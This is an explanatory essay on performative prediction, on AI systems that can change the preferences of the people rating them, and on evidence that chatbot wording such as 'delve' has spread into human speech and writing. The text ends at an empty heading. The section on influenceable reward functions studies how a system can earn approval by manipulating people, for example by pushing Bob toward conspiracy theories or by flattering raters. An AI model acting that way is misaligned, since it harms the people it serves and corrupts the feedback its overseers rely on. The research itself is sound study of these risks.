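A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model's use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model.

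Retraining can lead to a stable point. Suppose visitors to a video platform would watch a certain video for an average of 10 minutes without added prominence. The platform gives more prominence to videos with high forecasts, and each minute of forecast adds half a minute of watching, so a forecast of θ leads to an average of 10 + 0.5θ. Starting from a forecast of zero, the platform observes an average of 10 minutes and retrains, which raises the forecast to 10. Visitors then watch for 15 minutes, so the next forecast is 15, followed by 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20.

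At 20 the forecast has no average error. Someone who compared it with the viewing figures might conclude that the platform had measured how appealing the video was, but people now watch for twice as long as they would have without the forecast. The forecast's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it had no effect. Perdomo makes the same point about calibrated forecasts in general. The outcomes look as if they were drawn from the model's predictions, so an observer may think the model predicts them very well without influencing them.

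Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how much a change in the data or in θ can alter the slope of the loss, which determines where training goes next.
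- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, the loss is squared error, so β and γ are both 2, and ε is 0.5. The distance to 20 therefore halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If each minute of forecast added 1.5 minutes of watching, the forecasts would rise from 10 to 25 to 47.5 minutes and keep growing without limit. Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retrained forecasts then alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

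### Why a stable model may be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast need not be optimal. Suppose, for example, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that this chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of about 83% is too high, because the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Yet its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

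Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give its developers a reason to abandon it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that retraining can lead to the worst possible model. Suppose pupils who take the red bus to school are as able as those who take the blue bus, and teachers act on a model's forecasts of who will pass an exam. Each group's pass rate ends up four-fifths as far from 50% as its forecast was. If the model gives red-bus pupils a 100% chance and blue-bus pupils no chance, 90% of the first group pass and 10% of the second. The model is wrong about one pupil in ten, so its average squared error is 0.1. Retraining changes the forecasts to 90% and 10%, then to 82% and 18%, and eventually to 50% for everyone. The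 error is then 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

Perdomo shows that forecasts like those final ones can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Few parents would prefer the model that was right about nine pupils in ten, because its accuracy came from making the blue-bus pupils fail. The lowest performative risk is best only for someone who wants accurate predictions and does not care how they became accurate.

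### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has removed many of the conditions on how people may respond. Perdomo found that forecasters who may randomise can always produce calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes jump. In the toy case with the jump, they could publish 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The outcome would then be 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so forecasts and outcomes would both average 0.5, but every forecast would miss by 0.51.

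*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to any learning method that updates as data arrive and whose average loss, in the long run, is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. All of these methods converge to stability, whatever form D(θ) takes. The stable result may be a mixture of models, from which the developer draws one at random each time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach such a mixture with few changes of model, since deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

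Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what retraining converges to when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. He assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as the video's 10 minutes, and a multiple b of the current forecast θ. With b = 1.5, the forecasts grew without limit. If the platform adds a penalty for large forecasts, of strength 2 in Hardt's formula, each new forecast becomes (10 + 1.5θ)/3, and the forecasts settle at 6.67 minutes. Visitors then watch for 20 minutes, so the forecast is much too low. But the forecasts for a video whose independent part is 5 minutes would settle at 3.33, so the forecasts still reflect that the first video is twice as good as the second.

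Hardt also shows how to recover the original 10 minutes. In the sequence 10, 15, 17.5, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the second gives 15 − 5 = 10. A platform that kept its old forecasts could therefore estimate how much it had changed its viewers' behaviour, which it could not do from the final forecast alone. The calculation fails if the video's appeal or the viewers' response also changes over time.

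### When the standard moves as well

The loss function stays the same in all these models. The platform changes how long people watch, but a good forecast is still one close to the outcome. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, the raters may also start to judge answers differently after reading enough of the chatbot's own. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses shifts over time in the moral preferences people expressed when giving feedback to train AI.

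The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose raters have an ideal level of confidence for answers, which starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot always overshoots their current ideal by 2, perhaps because the reward model slightly overvalues confidence. After each round, the raters move their ideal a quarter of the way towards the answers they have seen. If S is the raters' standard and A = S + 2 is the level of the answers, then

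next S = S + ¼(A − S) = S + 0.5.

| Round | Raters' standard | Chatbot's answers | Measured gap | Gap from the first standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 55 | 57 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 12 |

Developers who check each version against their current raters would find the same small error every time and could reasonably think that nothing was changing. They could detect the drift by asking raters to judge an old answer again. Raters would find an answer at 52 to be 2 points too confident in round 0, but 8 points too timid by round 20.

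The answers rise by half a point each round, so in Hardt's terms b is exactly 1, and he shows that no stable point exists in that case. The drift would stop if something outside the loop pulled the raters' standard back. For example, if the raters also moved a tenth of the way back towards 50 each round, say because they keep talking to people who never use the chatbot, their standard would settle at 55.

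### Systems that can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when a system can earn more approval by changing its raters, which nobody in the previous example is trying to do.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. Normally one fixed reward function scores every step. To this model they add the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action may earn a different reward once the person has changed.

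In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob gives the first exposure a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the rewards Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to expose him every time. The original Bob never wants to be exposed, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob always wants to be, so no policy is best under both reward functions.

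The system can learn to change Bob without having that as a separate goal, because his reactions are part of the environment in which it learns to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. They also prove a result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to bring the change about. For example, a change that loses 100 units of reward once and then gains 1 per step produces a net gain after 100 steps.

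Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans a short way ahead would choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count, and find a cost in each:

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
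| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay immediately |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
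| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves that development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
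| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

The usual way of training chatbots resembles the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides information can win their approval by influencing their judgement. Carroll and colleagues say that the flattery other researchers have observed in chatbots is consistent with this account, though that does not establish it as the cause.

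Using the initial evaluation prevents the system from raising its score by changing the judge. But if a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model would not necessarily help. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a new reward model would record that preference correctly. His ratings agree with the system because it helped to form them, just as the viewing figures agreed with the forecast of 20 minutes.

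The initial-reward rule can give a system a reason to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes, and keeps him there no matter how badly he rates it.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids such cases by requiring a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every evaluation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but reply that if nothing else passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. This reply works well for a system that feeds people conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for a tutor, whose pupils may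 dislike being taught now and be grateful later. It is also unclear what inaction means for a chatbot that millions of people already use.

Helpful influence and manipulation can have the same mathematical description. If Bob hates exercise at first and loves it after an unpleasant month, the rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet most people would approve of a system that got him through the month. Carroll and colleagues also note that their example can be retold this way, and conclude that someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that designers already know how people's preferences change. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often it would fail in practice.

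The model also describes only one person, while standards for good schools or good answers are shared by many people who influence one another. Carroll and colleagues think it could be adapted to groups. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how norms change across a population, including how the changes depend on who is connected to whom.

Bob now values the theories for themselves, not because the system scores them highly. To represent a constitutive measure, his cognitive state would have to include the weight w that he gives to a measured result for its own sake. At the imaginary school, giving the test average a quarter of the weight raised the parents' rating of the school from 60 to 65. A system that maximised the parents' approval could gain those five points by persuading them to care about scores, without teaching the pupils anything. It would have this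 incentive whenever the measured result was better than the other things people valued.

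## Chatbot wording in human speech and writing

The example of the drifting raters relies on the assumption that people move towards the chatbot answers they read. Researchers can test part of that assumption because early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, most famously "delve", far more often than people did. If people say "delve" more often after reading a lot of chatbot text, then chatbots have changed how people use language, but not necessarily what people think good language is.

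Written texts are poor evidence of either effect because a researcher can have a chatbot improve the wording of her abstract and submit the result, "delve" included, without the word entering her own vocabulary. Unscripted conversation avoids this problem because speakers can't have a chatbot reword what they say as they talk.

The word "underscore" illustrates the difference between writing and speech. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that, after ChatGPT's release, "underscore" appeared in the full text of biomedical papers more often than any other chatbot-associated word it tracked. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that podcast speakers used the word less than its earlier trend predicted. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025),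 in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, searched 22 million words of podcast conversation and found no uses of the verb.

### "Delve" in podcasts

Yakura and colleagues revised their study in 2026, using a larger collection of podcasts. They began with about 1.4 million English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026 and kept 824,634 of them, totaling 737,083 hours. Each episode had to have at least two people taking turns and speech rated as spontaneous by a classifier, which they had trained on human ratings of hesitations, filler words and self-corrections. They transcribed all the audio with one program because YouTube's own transcripts show an odd rise in "um" from about May 2020, which they attribute to a change in YouTube's software.

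To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a method called *synthetic control*. It works as follows:

1. Ask several GPT models to polish thousands of human texts, and compare the words before and after. This gives every word a score for how strongly the models favour it.
2. For each month, count the share of episodes that contain "delve", going back six years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.
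3. Choose 100 comparison words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" over those six years. Leave out words that the models overuse or underuse. Also leave out the 20 words closest in meaning, because if people start to say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" is no longer a neutral comparison.
4. Find the weighted average of the comparison words that best matches "delve" before the release.
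5. Continue the same weighted average after the release. The gap between it and the real figures is the estimated effect.

If the weighted average predicts "delve" in 2% of episodes and the word actually occurs in 2.88%, its use is 44% above the counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues found roughly that increase in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. They also repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead, and none departed from its earlier pattern as sharply as "delve" did.

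The rise was about 32% in education podcasts, 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a general sample. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall. One would expect this order if the word spread from people who read a lot of chatbot text, but the study did not measure which speakers used ChatGPT.

The effect extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that the models favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their counterfactuals, 13 of them by a margin unlikely to be noise. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with various earlier release dates for ChatGPT, the effect disappeared, which makes a long-running fashion for formal words an unlikely explanation. Words that the models avoided did not become rarer in speech.

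By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to about 15% below its counterfactual level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

The method's weakest assumption is that ChatGPT didn't change how often people use the comparison words. If it changed how people speak in general, the counterfactual is wrong. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but argue that the gap between actual use and the counterfactual would still reflect which words ChatGPT uses disproportionately often.

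Anderson and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale and had no counterfactual. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from each of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, and looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots. Only 20 of the words occurred. Fourteen of those had become more common, but the increase was statistically significant for only five: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". Six had become rarer, two of them significantly, including "realm", which many people regard as a typical chatbot word. Together, the 20 words showed a moderate rise that was unlikely to be chance. Of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine", 42 became more common and 45 became rarer.

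Their estimate for "delve" is a rise of 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but it is not statistically significant. The word appears only about three or four times per million words, so the estimate rests on roughly 30 uses before 2022 and fewer than 50 after. The sample is also less balanced than it looks, because Lex Fridman's show supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones. A word that his guests happen to like would therefore seem to have spread.

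Anderson and colleagues do not claim that chatbots caused the rise. "Align" may be more common because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. Many of the words were already becoming more frequent in writing before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have only strengthened an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues answer much of this objection for speech with their tests, and ChatGPT probably caused some of the increase. The size of the increase across the whole population is far less certain, because podcast hosts and guests are an unusual group.

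### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The 496 participants played a guessing game with a chatbot. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked the matching picture and then described it aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". The choice was random, so any difference between participants who heard "mug" and those who heard "cup" must come from the chatbot.

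There were three outcomes:

| When | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | Described the target picture aloud | Used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% |
| After three minutes of unrelated puzzles | Described new pictures aloud for an imagined human player | Used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% |
| At the end | Chose which of the two words they would prefer to use | Chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time |

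Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect is about as large as researchers find when two people talk to each other, so it isn't peculiar to machines. But one chatbot can have this conversation with millions of people at once.

The experiment shows that people can pick up a word without meaning to and keep it for at least a few minutes. It doesn't show that "delve" entered podcasts this way, because everyone in the study already knew both "mug" and "cup", and each session ended soon after the puzzles. The podcast figures cover years but don't record what any speaker had read. The two parts of the study support each other, but the experiment doesn't show whether people keep a word for 18 months.

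### Where the overused words come from

Chatbots learn from human writing, yet they favour words people seldom use. Juzek and Ward suspected that this came from the stage of training in which people compare answers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), they gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before that stage and one from after it, and asked both to continue the text. "Underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the earlier version's continuations and 125 times in the later version's. "Nuanced" went from less than 1 to 51. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the earlier one did, and all but one of these were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

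Meta changed other things between the two versions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the feedback stage. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and about the same length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from African and Southeast Asian countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. In the 4,039 choices that remained after they excluded careless participants, raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

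That preference is tiny, about a tenth of a point on the usual scale for reward models, where a one-point gap predicts a 73% preference. But a chatbot gains that tenth of a point every time it chooses such a word, and training keeps pushing in the same direction until something stops it. The same reasoning applies to Llama, although its developers trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

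The experiment does not show why raters have this preference. They may be younger than most readers, or speak varieties of English in which these words are more common. They may also have been skimming unfamiliar text and taking a formal word as a sign of quality. If so, raters treated "underscore" as an indicator of good writing, and the chatbot learned to use the word more often. The two abstracts in each pair may also have differed in some other way that raters liked, though Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and found no clear pattern.

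Because "delve" was already notorious, this test excluded every abstract that contained it or any of 20 other well-known chatbot words.

### Em-dashes and changed meanings in writing

Em-dashes aren't pronounced, so evidence about them has to come from writing, which a chatbot may have written. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post their work before peer review. The share of Discussion sections with at least one em-dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards. It stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. There was almost no increase in Acknowledgements, which authors have little reason to polish.

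In *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), the same researcher counted em-dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Their frequency was nearly flat from 2021 to 2024 and then roughly doubled in 2025, including in offices that had been publishing throughout. This result is weaker because Czuma had promised in advance to treat it as confirmed only if his software removed nearly all the dashes in the releases' standard headings, and it left too many in. New staff may also explain some of the rise, since many offices would have hired in early 2025, after the election. He claims in neither study that chatbots caused the rise, though the timing suggests they did.

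Studies of vocabulary in writing mostly agree with this. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found chatbot-associated words 82% above their earlier trend in engineering abstracts, while comparable formal words did not rise. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast in news writing. But the number of words involved is small. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts it at slightly over a thousand, with plain words such as "good" and "happen" among those in decline.

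Some of the change in academic prose also predates chatbots. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed every paper from 44 years of the main conference on human-computer interaction. The papers had begun to use longer words before chatbots could have helped write them. Their vocabulary also became more varied, contrary to what people who fear a uniform machine style would expect.

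Chatbots can change what a text means as well as how it sounds. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. But participants with access chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a strong opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them.

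A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had three chatbots edit them. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the chatbots moved the essays further from their original meaning than the students' own revisions had, and mostly in the same direction. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The chatbot's grammar correction reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

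They also compared reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using software to detect which ones a chatbot had written. The machine-written reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance, and scored papers a full point higher on average. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that chatbots have begun to change the criteria researchers use to judge science. That conclusion goes too far, because a reviewer who submits a chatbot's text may pass on its criteria without holding them herself, just as an author may pass on the word "delve". Her review still affects the authors whose papers she helped to accept or reject.

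### Why "delve" fell below its old level

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed out, in early 2024, that ChatGPT overused it. "Significant", a less noticeable word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" also fell in medical abstracts, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. This is probably because some people stop using a word once it marks a text as machine-written.

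In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) make this argument about style in general. They measured how much easier a text was for a recent language model to predict than for an older one trained only on writing from before 2022, and treated a large gap as a sign of AI-like style. By mid-2023, the gap had grown by 23% in messages on the chat platform Discord and by 15% in computer science papers. By 2024, it had fallen 18% and 12% below those peaks, a decline they describe as active avoidance. When they sorted 2,100 Discord users by how their writing had changed, 18% had moved towards AI-like style and 21% had avoided it. The largest group, 41%, wrote more about AI but changed their style only moderately.

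Doshi and Li did not ask writers why they chose their words, so the avoidance is an inference. The timing fits this inference imperfectly, because the reversal started in late 2023, before the publicity about "delve". Doshi and Li also expected avoidance to be strongest in formal writing, where editors might object, but usage fell more on Discord.

The main rival explanation is that the chatbots changed. When Yakura and colleagues had different models polish scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold, GPT-4 Turbo about 100-fold and GPT-4o about 40-fold. GPT-5 used the word slightly less than the human authors had. An author who relied on ChatGPT throughout would therefore have stopped publishing "delve" without deciding to. Kosch and colleagues saw chatbot-associated words spike in conference papers around 2024 and then fade, which would fit either explanation.

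Newer models may well be the main reason "delve" has declined in written texts, but they explain its decline in speech less well. The word began to fall in podcasts around the middle of 2024, when GPT-4o had just become free to use and still greatly overused it. Less exposure should return speakers to their old habits, but it doesn't explain why, by early 2026, they used "delve" less than they did before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5 may have contributed to the later part of the fall, but it also no longer overuses most of the other words that earlier models overused, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained elevated in speech. Unlike those words, "delve" became the subject of jokes, which may be why speakers began to avoid it. This argument is suggestive at best, because the estimate for the general sample is imprecise, with an interval from 7% to 57% below the counterfactual.

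Experiments give less support to the idea that people deliberately avoid chatbot wording. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers who were warned that software would scan their work for AI wrote no differently from unwarned writers on any measure the study used. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit chatbot drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until they sounded like themselves. Measured by computer, the edited drafts moved towards each person's own style but stayed closer to the chatbot's. Em-dashes also kept spreading in medical papers through 2025, although by then people associated them with chatbots, much as they did "delve". People probably avoid only the few signs they have heard about and notice.

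### Using a word and thinking it good

On this evidence, chatbots have changed which words some people say, at least for a time. This is like the head of the imaginary school who drops music for mathematics. What people judge has changed, and their standard for judging it may or may not have changed too.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that people can copy a chatbot's wording without judging it to be better prose. Participants took up whichever of "mug" or "cup" the chatbot used, though nobody thinks "mug" is the finer word. The researchers suggest that people copy a word like "delve" because it sounds articulate, which would be a judgement about good prose. The experiment's final question, about which word participants would prefer to use, comes closest to testing such a standard, but it concerned labels for a picture, not the quality of a piece of writing.

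Writers' satisfaction is just as hard to interpret. In the essay study, people who relied heavily on the chatbot said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. Baumler and colleagues found that participants thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did, although the drafts kept much of the chatbot's style. These writers may have come to care less about sounding like themselves. It is just as possible that they didn't care about the task and were content with a text that was good enough, or that they didn't notice the difference.

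Kosch and colleagues describe how common usage could become a standard. Reviewers judge a paper's prose as well as its findings, so if dense, chatbot-like writing becomes normal in papers, authors who write differently may start to seem less competent. This is plausible, but they measured the papers, not the reviewers' opinions of them. Testing it would require asking readers to rate the same texts every few years, without telling them who or what wrote them, and checking whether the plainer texts' ratings fall relative to the others.

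Judging by "delve", the standard could also move the other way. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, raters mostly preferred abstracts with more of the overused words, but when those words included "nuanced", they chose those abstracts only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward had not planned to look at that word and want more data before drawing conclusions. But if readers now mark a text down because it sounds like a chatbot, they are applying a criterion that hardly anyone had in 2021, and they will also mark down people who have always written "delve".

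## Whether reward models change what people count as a good answer

Instead of turning against chatbot wording such as "delve", people could come to judge answers by the very qualities that training gave to chatbots. The argument that reward models are causing this has four premises:

1. A reward model preserves the judgements of some raters at one time, including their biases.
2. Answers that developers have optimised against reward models make up much of what people read.
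3. Reading these answers changes people's idea of a good answer.
4. The changed idea enters the next round of training, through new ratings or new instructions.

If all four are true, chatbots and people's standards for answers can change together indefinitely, as in the example of the imaginary raters, whose ideal level of confidence rose by half a point every round.

Even then, the reward model's score would not become part of most people's standard for a good answer. Parents at the imaginary school could look up its test average, but hardly any chatbot users ever see a reward score. Users might come to value long answers because reward models scored them highly, but the measure would then have changed their standard without becoming part of it. Developers do see the scores, so they could come to treat a higher score as part of what makes an answer good.

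### What raters reward

People don't always reward what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and safety, then held several conversations with chatbots. At the start of each conversation, up to four chatbots answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

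Length was the feature most strongly associated with high scores, although the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for its other features and which chatbot wrote it. Lists and headings were associated with scores about 2 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores about 2 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

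Participants who said they cared about a quality gave no more weight, on average, to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent it. But they did give higher scores to chatbots that *other* participants had found strong on that quality. So their stated priorities seem to have been real, but those priorities described impressions, which a simple count of phrases captures badly. For example, longer answers struck participants as more factual.

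A reward model trained on these scores would learn to favour longer answers. This may not be a bias, because many participants may have needed more information. The median answer had only 57 words, and by a rough automatic count, 24% of participants asked at least once for something longer or more detailed, while 7% asked for something shorter. The preference becomes a problem if developers keep using the same reward model once typical answers run to several hundred words, because it will still favour longer ones.

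Reward models seem to preserve much less of people's taste in writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The set excludes texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, and in each pair trained annotators had found one text more creative or better written. Four reward models of the standard kind, which output only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reward models reach 95% on a benchmark of more objective tasks, such as spotting factual errors.

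A model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% in English, but two others of that type reached 57% and 63%. The 52.7% average may be slightly wrong, because two of the four standard models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying mistake.

This result weakens the first premise. A reward model still scores one of two competent texts higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards writing like that one. But if the score has little to do with the annotators' taste, readers who learned their taste from the chatbot would be learning something closer to an accident than to a particular group's preferences. The reward models may agree better with the people whose ratings they were trained on, but the benchmark does not test this.

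Raters usually judge an answer before they have used it, which may also matter. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot answers immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. When participants changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence.

### How much chatbot text people read

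Figures on how many people use generative AI are easier to find than figures on how much of its output people read. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, cite a survey in which 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, and they expect the share has risen since. *Beyond Correctness* cites estimates that writing tasks account for over 40% of interactions with language models, so much of the output probably reaches people other than the user. Neither figure measures what share of people's reading came from a chatbot.

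Chatbots may write only a small share of what most people read. Suppose a woman reads 10,000 words a day, 500 of them from a chatbot. That 5% seems too little to change her idea of good prose. But if she takes all her practical questions to the chatbot, it may have written nearly every answer she has read this year about removing a stain or disputing a bill. It is therefore more plausible that chatbots change people's standards for answers to questions than for writing in general.

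### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

The best evidence that people's standards for answers can change comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the researchers who analysed the PRISM data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

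For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise, because the share still rose by 1.30 points a month among easy questions in English. A change in who was voting does not seem to explain it either, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among repeat voters, whom the researchers identified by network address. People who first voted in later months were also harsher from their first vote.

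But voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed. When they picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend during 2024.

This is close to asking people to judge old answers again, the check that would have exposed the drifting raters. The old answers did get worse verdicts. But if voters had come to want different qualities from an answer, one would expect them to start preferring the other model in many pairs. Instead, they seem to have kept roughly the same order of preference while judging more answers to be bad. The votes are good evidence that people became more demanding, but only weak evidence that the qualities they wanted stayed the same, because the two-thirds figure pools many pairs and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

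It is also uncertain whether exposure to better chatbots made the voters harsher. Chen and colleagues had no record of what else voters had read, and the models on the site improved almost steadily over time, so anything else that grew over those months could be the cause. Because the site chose which models each visitor saw, they could test for an immediate effect. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, which rules out a large immediate contrast effect but not a gradual change.

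An experiment could test this directly. Chen and colleagues propose exposing people to stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, then having everyone rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up later. No completed experiment of this kind is known. To test the claim about reward models, the experiment would also have to vary the style of the answers people receive. For a month, one group could receive short, plain answers while another received the same information in long answers with headings.

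### Trained readers, general readers and labels

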